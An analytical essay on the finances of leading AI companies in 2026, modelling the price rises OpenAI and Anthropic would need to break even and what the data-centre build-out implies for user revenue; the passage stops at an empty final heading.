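OpenAI is trying to earn money from its free users through advertising. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in $1 billion on an annualised basis. On 3 December the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the figure had risen from $2 billion to $3 billion in less than a month. 虎嗅 notes that the $3 billion figure annualises advertising sales from Cyber Monday, one of the busiest online shopping days of the year. Taken at face value, it is about 6 per cent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, or less than $3 a year for each free user. That would roughly match PitchBook's estimate of what free users cost to serve in 2025, but advertising would have to grow about fifteenfold to close the adjusted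 loss by itself.

Sales to businesses have made more difference. Consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of revenue at the start of 2026. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the enterprise business had doubled in the third quarter and now supplied more than half of revenue. OpenAI has put more resources into Codex, its coding tool for businesses, and dropped other projects, including a video app. A company can increase its spending many times over as it moves from using AI to help its programmers to running most of its software development through agents, while a subscriber on a flat plan pays a fixed fee.

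Some of these customers came because OpenAI was cheap. It cut prices in July, and 金融界 cites third-party data showing that its new customers included businesses looking for a less expensive alternative to Anthropic's Claude. These businesses would presumably be among the first to leave if OpenAI raised its prices again.

### Working out the price rise

Suppose OpenAI multiplies all its prices by *m*. If the price elasticity is *e*, customers then buy *m*^(−*e*) times as much as before. Revenue, which was *R*, becomes *R* × *m* × *m*^(−*e*), or *R* × *m*^(1−*e*). The cost of serving customers, *V*, falls in line with the amount they buy. Research, staff and other costs, *F*, stay the same. OpenAI breaks even when

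*R* × *m*^(1−*e*) = *F* + *V* × *m*^(−*e*)

In the third quarter, *R* was $10 billion, and *F* and *V* together were $20.9 billion, excluding share-based pay. If the gross margin was still 39 per cent, as in the first quarter, *V* was $6.1 billion and *F* was $14.8 billion.

| Price elasticity | Price multiple needed | Price multiple needed if revenue must also cover pay in shares |
|---|---|---|
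| 0 (nobody buys less) | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.75 | 6.9 | 11 |
| 1 | No price is high enough | No price is high enough |

If the price elasticity of demand were one half, OpenAI would have to charge 3.3 times as much to break even, and customers would buy 45 per cent less. Revenue would be about $18.2 billion, enough to cover the $14.8 billion of fixed costs and the $3.4 billion cost of serving the remaining demand. If the elasticity were one, the fixed costs alone would exceed revenue at any price.

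The result isn't very sensitive to the gross margin. At 33 per cent instead of 39, the multiple for an elasticity of one half falls slightly, to 3.2, because more of OpenAI's costs would disappear when customers left.

The multiple depends more on whether those costs would disappear. A subscriber who cancels can keep using the free version of ChatGPT, which still costs OpenAI money to run. If half of the serving cost is spent on free users and doesn't fall when prices rise, the multiple increases from 3.3 to 3.8. If none of the serving cost falls, it is 4.4.

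Nearly all of the price rise would pay for research. In the first quarter, OpenAI's costs other than research, including share-based pay, were $6.4 billion, against revenue of $5.7 billion. Raising prices by 12 per cent would have covered those costs if customers had kept buying the same amount. With a price elasticity of demand of one half, the rise needed would have been 16 per cent.

### What we know about elasticity

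The best available estimates of the elasticity are still the three that Demirer and colleagues made from 32,539 daily observations on OpenRouter. The simplest gives 0.55, which is too low because good models both cost more and attract more use. Comparing hosts of the same model raises the estimate to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, 1.11, also allows for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. The statistical uncertainty is considerable, with a plausible range of about 0.7 to 1.5.

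If OpenAI's price elasticity of demand were 1.11, no price rise could eliminate its loss, though a modest one would reduce it. Charging 50 per cent more would reduce revenue slightly and serving costs by over a third, so the money left after serving costs would rise from $3.9 billion to about $5.7 billion.

The elasticity of 1.11 is probably too high for a price rise across the whole industry because it reflects switching between hosts. Demirer and colleagues also expect the elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. OpenRouter's software picks the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the response to price comes from the software rather than from customers' decisions.

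The elasticity estimate covers only open models because the prices of closed models hardly ever change. Weighted by use, 0.9 per cent of weekly price observations for closed models involved a change, compared with 10.5 per cent for open ones. So there is no comparable estimate for GPT-6 or Claude. Nobody knows, either, whether an elasticity measured from small daily price differences would hold if prices tripled. Over a year or more, firms could redesign their software to use fewer tokens or move it to another model, so demand could respond much more strongly.

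OpenAI would probably have trouble raising prices alone, judging by OpenRouter's figures since September. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, reached 23.9 per cent of estimated spending there, while GPT-6.2 Astra had 5.9 per cent at the same point after its release. In the meantime, Anthropic and Google had released strong new models, some of Google's far cheaper. OpenAI's customers on OpenRouter evidently had alternatives, and the newer model took a smaller share even without a price rise. I am therefore inclined to put the elasticity above one half for a rise by OpenAI alone, and below one for a rise by every leading company.

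### The gap per subscriber

An adjusted loss of $10.9 billion a quarter, divided among 100 million paying users, is about $36 a month each. By this calculation, the $20 subscription would have to cost about $56 to cover the loss.

The $18 figure is misleading. More than half of OpenAI's revenue comes from businesses, many of which buy tokens by the million and have no "users" in this sense. If businesses bore their share of the increase, each subscriber would pay less than $18 a month extra. The calculation also applies the same increase to the $8 and $200 plans, and it assumes that nobody cancels.

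A ChatGPT subscriber who could get a similar answer from Gemini for $20 has little reason to pay OpenAI $56, though many users might think the extra $36 worth paying if they had no alternative. Caoui (2025), a preliminary study, used people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers to estimate consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. It estimated that the surplus grew by $37 to $53 per user per month between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the models became more intelligent. This estimate measures the benefit of having the whole range of chatbots to choose from, rather than the benefit of ChatGPT alone.

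### Growth instead of higher prices

OpenAI expects to close the gap with revenue from more customers, more use by each business, advertising and new products such as cybersecurity tools, rather than by doubling its prices. It also expects each request to become cheaper to serve.

If OpenAI grows as it forecasts, it will need a much smaller price rise in 2027 than in 2026. In 2026 it expects to use $45 billion of cash on revenue of $35 billion, so prices would have to be about 2.3 times as high to cover its spending if nobody bought less. In 2027 it expects to use $40 billion on revenue of $105 billion, and prices would have to rise by 38 per cent on the same assumption. With a price elasticity of demand of one half and a gross margin of 39 per cent, the 2027 rise would be about 58 per cent. Even with an elasticity of one, a high enough price would cover its spending, because revenue would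 by then exceed fixed costs.

Lower serving costs would close OpenAI's losses only if revenue also grew. Even if serving had cost nothing in the third quarter, the company would still have been $4.8 billion short. It would need revenue of $38 billion a quarter to cover that quarter's fixed costs at present prices and a 39 per cent margin. At a 60 per cent margin it would need about $25 billion, slightly less than the quarterly average in its forecast for 2027.

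But fixed costs, excluding stock compensation, rose from about $9.2 billion in the first quarter to $14.8 billion in the third, assuming the gross margin was unchanged. Gross profit rose by only $1.7 billion over the same period. OpenAI's computing contracts make it hard to slow spending if sales disappoint.

The revenue forecast also requires fast growth. If OpenAI's annualised revenue were $50 billion at the start of 2027 and grew at a steady rate, it would have to reach about $190 billion by the end of December for the company to take in $105 billion that year. Zitron, who published the 2025 accounts, doubted in June that OpenAI could become profitable. 虎嗅 describes how slower growth could make investors reluctant, so that OpenAI can afford less computing, its models fall behind, and growth slows further.

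Two flat months are weak evidence for that. Revenue grew by only 18 per cent in the second quarter and then by nearly 50 per cent in the third, after OpenAI released new models and cut prices. But OpenAI could miss its forecast even if it kept growing. If revenue only doubled in 2027, to $70 billion, and fixed costs were as planned, the company would use about $54 billion of cash instead of $40 billion. That $54 billion is more than half of the cash it held at the end of September.

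## Anthropic's prospectus: a company close to break-even

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $17.0 billion and spent about $14.4 billion, excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable charges. On nearly the same basis, OpenAI took in $10.0 billion and spent $20.9 billion. With all operating costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. A price rise of about 3.3 per cent would have erased that loss if customers had kept buying the same amount.

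Anthropic's figures are firmer than OpenAI's because the company had to publish them in a prospectus, which US companies file with the securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, with accounts up to the end of June. An amendment of 2 November added the third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes that quarter in detail. The figures for 2026 are unaudited.

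### Revenue, computing and losses

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Computing and infrastructure | $3.4bn | $5.6bn | $9.9bn |
| Other running costs | $3.0bn | $5.0bn | $7.7bn |
| Operating result | −$1.7bn | +$1.0bn | −$0.6bn |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Most of these numbers come from the amendment, as reported in *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The first-quarter costs and result, and the second-quarter computing costs, are calculated from the totals.

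The last row shows the measure that Anthropic emphasises. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) puts it at about 40 cents in early 2025. The growth rates reported in *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) imply that it was about 68 cents by the third quarter of that year. So within a year Anthropic went from losing money on its computing alone to earning twice what the computing cost.

In the third quarter Anthropic needed $1.78 of revenue per dollar of computing to cover all its running costs, and it earned $1.72.

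The company's net loss for the same quarter was $23.3 billion, about forty times the operating loss. Nearly all of the difference comes from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If an investor lends $1 billion that can be exchanged for a fixed number of shares, and the shares then triple in value, the company owes something worth $3 billion. Accounting rules make it record a $2 billion loss, although no cash has left. This loss grows as investors value Anthropic more highly. Revaluing such notes and similar instruments cost Anthropic $21.9 billion on paper in the third quarter and $94.3 billion over nine months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the notes have in effect already turned into shares, so the charge is of little use for judging whether Claude pays its way.

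Anthropic's loss for 2025 was similar. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, puts it at $42 billion, of which $34 billion was an accounting charge.

Anthropic's cash flow looks very different. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of 2026, before spending on equipment. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

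### What the 85 per cent margin measures

Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* highlights a margin far higher than any in the table above. The 85 per cent figure matches Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion and cost of revenue was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

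The ratio of revenue to computing costs includes the chips that train new models and run experiments, which the gross margin leaves out. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half went on research, and less than a third on serving customers. Halving research would therefore raise the ratio sharply without making any request cheaper to serve.

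| Costs subtracted from revenue, first half of 2026 | What is left |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 85% |
| All computing, including research | 45% |
| All running costs except pay in shares and some one-off items | About 10% |
| All running costs | −4% |

许's *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* summarises a discussion in which analysts at SemiAnalysis used several of these measures: 85 per cent for serving, 41 per cent after computing and nearly 90 per cent for "incremental" gross margin, the share of each additional dollar of revenue left after serving it. Kahn's growth rates give a similar incremental margin. They imply that in the first half of 2025 Anthropic spent about $1.0 billion on serving and had revenue of about $1.2 billion, a gross margin of only 12 per cent. Over the following year revenue rose by $15.1 billion and serving costs by $1.4 billion, so Anthropic kept 91 cents of each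 extra dollar after serving costs.

SemiAnalysis had estimated lower margins before the filing. In July it put Anthropic's margin on API sales above 80 per cent and its company-wide margin, which also covers subscriptions, at 60 per cent or more, according to 许 in *SemiAnalysis：Anthropic三季度利润将突破10亿美元*.

Epoch AI used chip prices to estimate that Anthropic makes a margin of 75 to 92 per cent on tokens sold at list price, and the filing also makes that estimate look much more plausible. It doesn't prove the estimate, because serving cost more than $2.4 billion if Anthropic books the computing for free users as marketing. But even if serving had accounted for a third of the computing bill, the gross margin would have been 82 per cent.

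OpenAI's gross margin was 39 per cent in the first quarter. A large part of the gap with Anthropic must come from the billion people who use ChatGPT without paying. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which pay for nearly everything they use.

Anthropic can't treat its 85 per cent margin as spare money. Most of it goes on research, which is close to a running cost because more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old (Azhar, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*).

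### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic attributes its return to a loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing rented on short-term contracts and about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity.

The donation charge used no cash and is unrelated to the cost of AI. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, and could have charged 8 per cent less and still broken even on the same sales volume. SemiAnalysis's July forecast of a $1 billion profit was between the reported result and the $1.4 billion.

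Short-term computing matters more. It made up half of the quarter's computing bill, and Anthropic says it costs significantly more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract. One supplier is Elon Musk's xAI. SemiAnalysis's analysts believe that xAI charges Anthropic three to four times the market price and can take the chips back at 90 days' notice, according to 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. Anthropic would have avoided its operating loss if it had paid just 11 per cent less for short-term capacity. If all of that capacity cost twice the long-term rate, long-term contracts would have saved $2.5 billion and produced a profit of $1.9 billion.

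Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports a third-quarter adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter. Adjusted profit rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion. Growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million.

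The 3.3 per cent price rise is the $567 million loss divided by $17.0 billion of revenue. If the gross margin was still 85 per cent, the formula used for OpenAI gives a rise of about 6 per cent with a price elasticity of one half. At the same elasticity, OpenAI would have had to charge 3.3 times as much as it did. With an elasticity of one, Anthropic's necessary rise is 29 per cent.

These calculations assume that Anthropic's costs fall when customers buy less, but it has to pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not. If serving costs did not fall at all, Anthropic would have to raise prices by 7 per cent to break even with an elasticity of one half, and no increase would be enough with an elasticity of one.

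### Who pays Anthropic

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79 per cent of its revenue, from usage charges in the first nine months of 2026. The other $6.9 billion came from subscriptions, so Anthropic has fewer of the heavy flat-rate users who cost more to serve than they pay.

SemiAnalysis calculates that a $200 monthly plan from a leading laboratory can provide tokens worth $8,000 to $12,000 at API prices, and that the laboratory loses money once average use reaches 5 to 10 per cent of that amount. This threshold looks a little low. At a gross margin of 85 per cent, those tokens cost $1,200 to $1,800 to serve, so the plan breaks even at 11 to 17 per cent. On either estimate, a subscriber who uses most of the allowance costs the laboratory several times the fee.

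About 11,900 large customers, which had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, accounted for 74 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. About 250 of them had spent more than $10 million each. The remaining 26 per cent came from roughly 40 million smaller customers, who spent an average of about $230 a year.

The five largest customers supplied about 25 per cent of revenue over nine months, though no single one supplied more than 10 per cent. Their share was 21 per cent in the third quarter, down from an implied 29 per cent or so in the first half. Azhar doesn't regard this concentration as a major problem, but customers spending an average of $1.7 billion each over nine months could probably negotiate a discount. If one of them moved half of its work to OpenAI, Anthropic would lose more revenue within a year than its third-quarter operating loss.

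Anthropic also depends on cloud companies. About 48 per cent of its revenue comes through their marketplaces, mainly Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion. Amazon and Google also rent Anthropic much of its computing power, and Google sells a competing model on Vertex. A large firm that buys Claude through Bedrock may take months to approve a new model, which slows switching both to rivals and to Anthropic's latest models.

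Existing customers have driven most of the growth. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that a group of customers who spent $1 a year earlier now spend $9. Few businesses have seen this, and it can't continue for long. A company whose bill has risen from $1 million to $9 million is likely to look hard at what it gets for the money, as Uber did, before accepting a bill of $81 million next year.

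SemiAnalysis thinks customers have plenty of room to spend more. Fortune 500 companies that use Anthropic spend only about 0.1 per cent of their operating expenses on it, or less than $8 per employee per month. SemiAnalysis also notes that the heaviest-using 5 per cent of business users spend $18,000 a year each, while users without Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, spend less than $75 a month. It is unclear whether accountants or lawyers will ever use as many tokens as programmers. According to the prospectus, knowledge workers generate more than $40 trillion of economic value a year, but Lorica points out that this is not the revenue available to sellers of AI models.

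Anthropic could also lose a small part of its current revenue by enforcing its own rules. The company estimates that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of revenue over the nine months, or roughly $2 billion. Cutting them all off would have more than doubled the operating loss for the period unless other customers had used the freed capacity.

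Most customers can leave at short notice. At the end of September, customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of services that Anthropic had yet to deliver, only a fifth of what Anthropic must pay under its own contracts in the twelve months from October 2026. Kahn reports that Anthropic is trying to secure more of these commitments by offering cheaper tokens to firms that sign non-cancellable, multi-year contracts with a minimum spend.

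### $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic has committed itself to spend about $895.4 billion, substantially all of it on computing and infrastructure. The timetable runs to 2045:

- $69.8 billion falls due by the end of September 2027.
- $447.5 billion in all, including that first year, falls due before 2031.
- Nearly all of the remaining $447.9 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

People still cite smaller totals from earlier in the autumn. Dina put the total at $518 billion in September and said Anthropic could not cancel most of it. Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases in the October filing, or as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Some of the increase comes from contracts signed after the end of September, which the November total includes.

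吕 reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion belongs to arrangements that have not yet taken effect and that carry termination rights or conditions, such as a partner obtaining finance or a building being ready. That leaves about $682 billion without such conditions. According to the SemiAnalysis analysts, some of the shorter contracts commit Anthropic for only 90 days. These short contracts are more expensive, and Anthropic signs long ones largely to stop relying on them.

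Suppliers have taken on risk too. One of the SemiAnalysis analysts says that before the share sale, nobody could finance a data centre on Anthropic's credit alone. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) describes how the chip designer Broadcom backed one large purchase.

The $447.5 billion covers October 2026 to December 2030, an average of about $105 billion a year. To keep earning $1.72 for each dollar of computing, Anthropic would need revenue to average about $181 billion a year, 2.7 times the $68 billion a year it earns at its third-quarter pace.

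Steady growth of 50 per cent a year would produce that average and bring annual revenue to about $380 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic grew by nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter alone. OpenAI forecasts $350 billion for 2030, so customers would have to spend more than $700 billion a year with the two companies for both to meet their plans.

The $181 billion depends on strong assumptions and isn't a forecast. It assumes that Anthropic's other costs grow as fast as its computing costs. If they stayed at the third-quarter level, excluding the donation charge, Anthropic would break even on revenue of $128 billion a year. The calculation also assumes that present commitments cover all of Anthropic's computing until 2031, though Mowshowitz expects it to need more. And it spreads the spending evenly, although spending is lower in the first year. The average for the remaining years is $116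 billion a year, and at the same ratio Anthropic would need about $200 billion of annual revenue to break even.

Slower growth would strain Anthropic's finances but wouldn't necessarily bankrupt it. If revenue grew by 25 per cent a year and other costs stayed flat, Anthropic would fall about $63 billion short by the end of 2030. It had $146.6 billion of cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised more when it listed in November. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the listing, Anthropic planned to sell 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would bring in roughly $59 billion before fees. With no revenue growth, the shortfall would be about $255 billion, more than the September funds and the share proceeds combined, and Anthropic would have to get out of some contracts or find new investors.

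On 27 October, SemiAnalysis's analysts found Anthropic's commitments reassuring. They compared $500 billion of commitments with annualised revenue of $80 billion, a ratio of about six, and recalled that OpenAI had once promised $1.4 trillion on annualised revenue of $20 billion. The amendment later gave the full total for Anthropic, which is about eleven times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's commitments, estimated at $750 billion, are now about fifteen times its annualised revenue, although they fall due much sooner.

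### Volume instead of higher prices

Anthropic couldn't realistically meet these commitments by charging its present customers more. If the price elasticity of demand is one half, prices would have to rise sevenfold to bring revenue to 2.7 times its present level, and customers would buy over 60 per cent fewer tokens. These customers would then need much less computing, even though Anthropic would have many new chips.

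The contracts make sense only if customers use the capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the data centres' planned power draw at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028. SemiAnalysis estimates that Anthropic now earns more than $60 million a year from each megawatt it uses to serve customers, up from about $16 million a year ago. If Anthropic used a third of 15 gigawatts to serve customers, it could reach $181 billion of revenue with only $36 million per megawatt. Revenue per megawatt could therefore fall by 40 per cent and Anthropic could still reach that total. Token prices could fall by more than 40 per cent if newer chips produce more tokens from the same power.

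This rough estimate assumes that customers will want several times as many tokens, but it does show the direction of Anthropic's pricing incentives. Anthropic has to pay for chips even when they are idle, so if demand falls short it has more reason to cut prices than to raise them. It has less reason to cut them while capacity is scarce, as it was in the third quarter, because a company that pays a premium for emergency computing can do without some customers. The long-term contracts should end that scarcity. Kahn reports that Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it may have to reduce token prices.

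Azhar finds that the prospectus does not answer the main question, whether Anthropic can keep growing fast enough to pay for the computing it has ordered. The company acknowledges that it must expand rapidly to meet its commitments, but it also expects its growth rate to decline. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the costs that Anthropic would accept to reduce them. This matters to buyers of the shares because if Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons, it would have less to sell while still paying for expensive computing capacity.

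Some critics also accused Anthropic of hiding a weak third quarter by leaving it out of the first filing. Mowshowitz thought 26 days was too short to prepare the accounts to the required standard, and the amendment included them a week later. The amendment still left blank Anthropic's own figure for annualised revenue at the end of October. Sacra estimates it at $80 billion, up from $65 billion in July, which is about 7 per cent growth a month. Anthropic's commitments require growth of 50 per cent a year, or about 3.4 per cent a month, so on Sacra's estimate it was still growing about twice as fast as required.

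## The data-centre build-out: what users would have to pay for it

OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. In the same quarter, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of it went on data centres and the chips inside them.

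These sums come from different stages of one supply chain. A user pays a model company, which pays a data-centre owner for computing, and the owner pays Nvidia or another chip maker. If a business pays Anthropic $100, some of that money becomes Amazon's revenue and then a chip maker's, so adding up "AI revenue" along the chain counts some of the same dollars two or three times. Payments from users and advertisers must eventually fund the whole chain.

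### What the largest companies are spending

| Capital spending planned for 2026 | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn |
| Total | over $640bn | $720–740bn |

Fitzgerald compiled these figures from the companies' guidance. Microsoft's plan was $5 billion higher in July, and the company lowered it because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

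The companies have promised far more for later years. Bloomberg counted over $3 trillion of future spending by these four and Oracle at the end of October (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*). Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its total a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion is for leases that have yet to begin, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total includes some things unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware, but leaves out existing leases and debt. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own computing contracts shouldn't be added to it, because the cloud companies are building partly to fulfil them.

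Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses generate. *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026) reports that JPMorgan expects the largest cloud companies to have operating cash flow of over $900 billion in 2027 and capital spending of over $1.1 trillion. These companies can still report profits while their spending exceeds their cash flow.

### From capital to yearly revenue

A data-centre owner needs enough revenue each year to pay for power and upkeep, to replace the chips and eventually the building, and to give investors a return. The yearly payment that repays capital *K* over *n* years with a return of *r* is the one banks use for mortgages:

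*K* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^(−*n*))

Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. Suppose $24 billion of the $38 billion buys chips, servers and networking, and $14 billion buys the building, cooling and electrical equipment, which last 20 years. This split is consistent with the investment Estrada mentions of $15 million per megawatt, or $15 billion per gigawatt, which is too little to include the chips. Investors want a return of 10 per cent a year.

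| Yearly cost of one gigawatt | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing chips and servers | $4.0bn | $8.0bn |
| Replacing the building | $0.7bn | $0.7bn |
| Return to investors | $2.5bn | $2.6bn |
| Power and other running costs | $0.9bn | $0.9bn |
| Revenue needed | $8.1bn | $12.2bn |

Halving the life of the chips raises the required revenue by about half. The owner of a data centre with 400,000 chips needs about $2.30 per chip-hour if the chips last six years and $3.50 if they last three, assuming tenants rent every chip all the time.

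The return that investors demand matters less than chip life, though it has recently become a problem for some builders. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, pays about 7 per cent on most of its existing debt, but *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that buyers of its newer bonds want 15 to 16 per cent. In the six-year example, raising the return from 7 to 15 per cent adds $2.2 billion a year, while the shorter chip life adds $4.1 billion.

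These are the data-centre owner's costs. The model company that rents the gigawatt of capacity also has to pay its staff, so it needs more revenue than this from its users.

### How long a chip lasts

A chip can stop being worth running while it still works. New chips give about 30 per cent more computing per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). After three years, an old chip therefore competes with chips that give 2.2 times as much computing per dollar, and after six years, nearly five times as much. If rents fell in step, the owner couldn't collect the same $8.1 billion every year. It would need to collect about $11.5 billion in the first year, because the amount would fall to $5 billion by the sixth.

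Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from a firm that tracks chip rents, argues that older chips will stay useful for longer than people assume because companies can run open-weight models on them cheaply. It estimates that this costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented hardware if the chips are always busy.

Rental prices give this some support. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* finds that the median posted rent for chips dating from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026, when some of them were six years old. Rent for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. But running a chip costs only about 26 cents an hour in the example above, so even $1.06 would probably make it worth keeping an old one switched on.

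An old chip keeps earning rent only while a data centre has room for it. A data centre has a fixed supply of electricity, so an owner who can get new chips may earn more by using that power for them and scrapping the old ones. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) mentions a concern that chip makers will soon supply more chips than data centres can house. In that case, working chips could be scrapped early. The rents of 2026 come from a period of shortage, so they are better evidence that a six-year working life is possible than that it is safe to assume.

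### Published estimates of the revenue required

In November 2025 JPMorgan estimated that the industry would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to earn 10 per cent on its AI investments through 2030. The bank equated this to $34.72 a month from each of the roughly 1.5 billion iPhone users, or $180 a month from every Netflix subscriber, according to OODA Loop's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend*. The revenue would have to continue "into perpetuity", according to the bank's report, as quoted in 3DTested's *USD650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10 percent return*. In *How is AI being monetized?*, an article from JPMorgan's asset-management arm, Aliaga (2026) calls this feasible but "a high bar".

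The November estimate of $650 billion a year may be too low. By June 2026 JPMorgan had raised its estimate of the investment from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Even on the lower figure, a 10 per cent return would take $510 billion a year, leaving only $140 billion for power, staff and replacement chips. If chips and servers make up the same share of the spending as in the gigawatt example and last six years, replacing them would take about $540 billion a year. So unless the November estimate assumed a much smaller investment, it allows too little for replacing chips and servers.

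Applying the gigawatt example to the full $5.5 trillion gives about $1.2 trillion a year, or $62 a month per iPhone user.

Bain & Company, a consultancy, reached a still higher figure in September 2025. It expected the industry to need about $500 billion of capital spending a year by 2030, a level the four largest spenders together have already passed. From the history of cloud companies, Bain estimated that spending on this scale requires $2 trillion of annual revenue, $800 billion more than it thought the industry would earn. The $2 trillion would be $107 a month per iPhone user, but it is meant to cover all of a cloud company's costs, so it should be higher than an estimate of what the data centres alone must earn.

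| Estimate | Yearly revenue needed | Monthly charge per iPhone user |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $650bn | $35 |
| $5.5 trillion invested, chips lasting six years | $1.2tn | $62 |
| Bain, September 2025 | $2tn | $107 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | $130bn (actual) | $7 |

The last row combines OpenAI's $50 billion with Sacra's estimate of $80 billion for Anthropic. It leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, much of which they don't report separately.

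Few iPhone users will pay $35 a month, let alone $62, so businesses would have to provide most of the money. According to Aliaga's figures, large firms spend between $1,000 and $3,500 a year per employee on software. If they spent the same amount again on AI, they would need between 190 million and 650 million employees in total to raise $650 billion. Firms could also pay for AI out of their existing software budgets or out of wages. The source makes no difference to the data-centre owner.

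Comparing $130 billion with these estimates is also unfair to the model companies, because most of the $5.5 trillion hasn't been spent yet. It is fairer to compare it with the cost of the computing they use now. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. At $8.1 billion a gigawatt, 10 to 12 gigawatts cost between $81 billion and $97 billion a year, well within the two companies' revenue. If chips last only three years, the cost is $122 billion to $146 billion, which would take all of that revenue. Prices would have to rise by about a third to cover the extra cost, if nobody bought less.

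Users already pay enough to support the data centres behind OpenAI and Anthropic, provided the chips last, but they don't yet pay for the capacity still to come.

Chatbot revenue has to cover only part of the build-out. According to Epoch AI, the five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google and Meta use much of theirs to choose which posts and advertisements to show, and recover the cost from advertisers.

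Revenue has to grow, though, not just token use. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that businesses' use of AI has surged while their spending on it has slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the firms using AI most are slowing their spending fastest.

### Nvidia's share

If users won't pay more, cheaper computing could still let their payments cover the chain's costs. Part of the price of computing is the chip maker's profit. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, or 56 cents of every dollar, in the quarter it reported in November 2026 (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). OpenAI's adjusted loss for the third quarter was about a sixth of that profit.

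Chips and servers in the gigawatt example cost $60,000 per chip. Suppose Nvidia receives $40,000 of this and makes its usual profit, about $22,600. If competition halved that profit, the yearly cost of a gigawatt would fall by an eighth, from $8.1 billion to about $7.0 billion. If Nvidia made no profit, the cost would fall by a quarter.

The effect on users would be smaller. Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing in the third quarter. Even if Nvidia made no profit and data-centre owners passed on the full saving, Anthropic could cut its prices by only about 15 per cent without widening its operating loss. Anthropic could keep the saving instead, which would more than erase that loss. A similar saving would fall far short of covering the loss at OpenAI, which spends two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

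Google and Amazon already make their own chips, and Anthropic uses both. JPMorgan expects the industry to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, according to Parekh. Nvidia has little reason to cut its prices while customers buy everything it and its rivals can make. More supply could give it a reason, even if no rival chip were better than Nvidia's.

### What chips rent for

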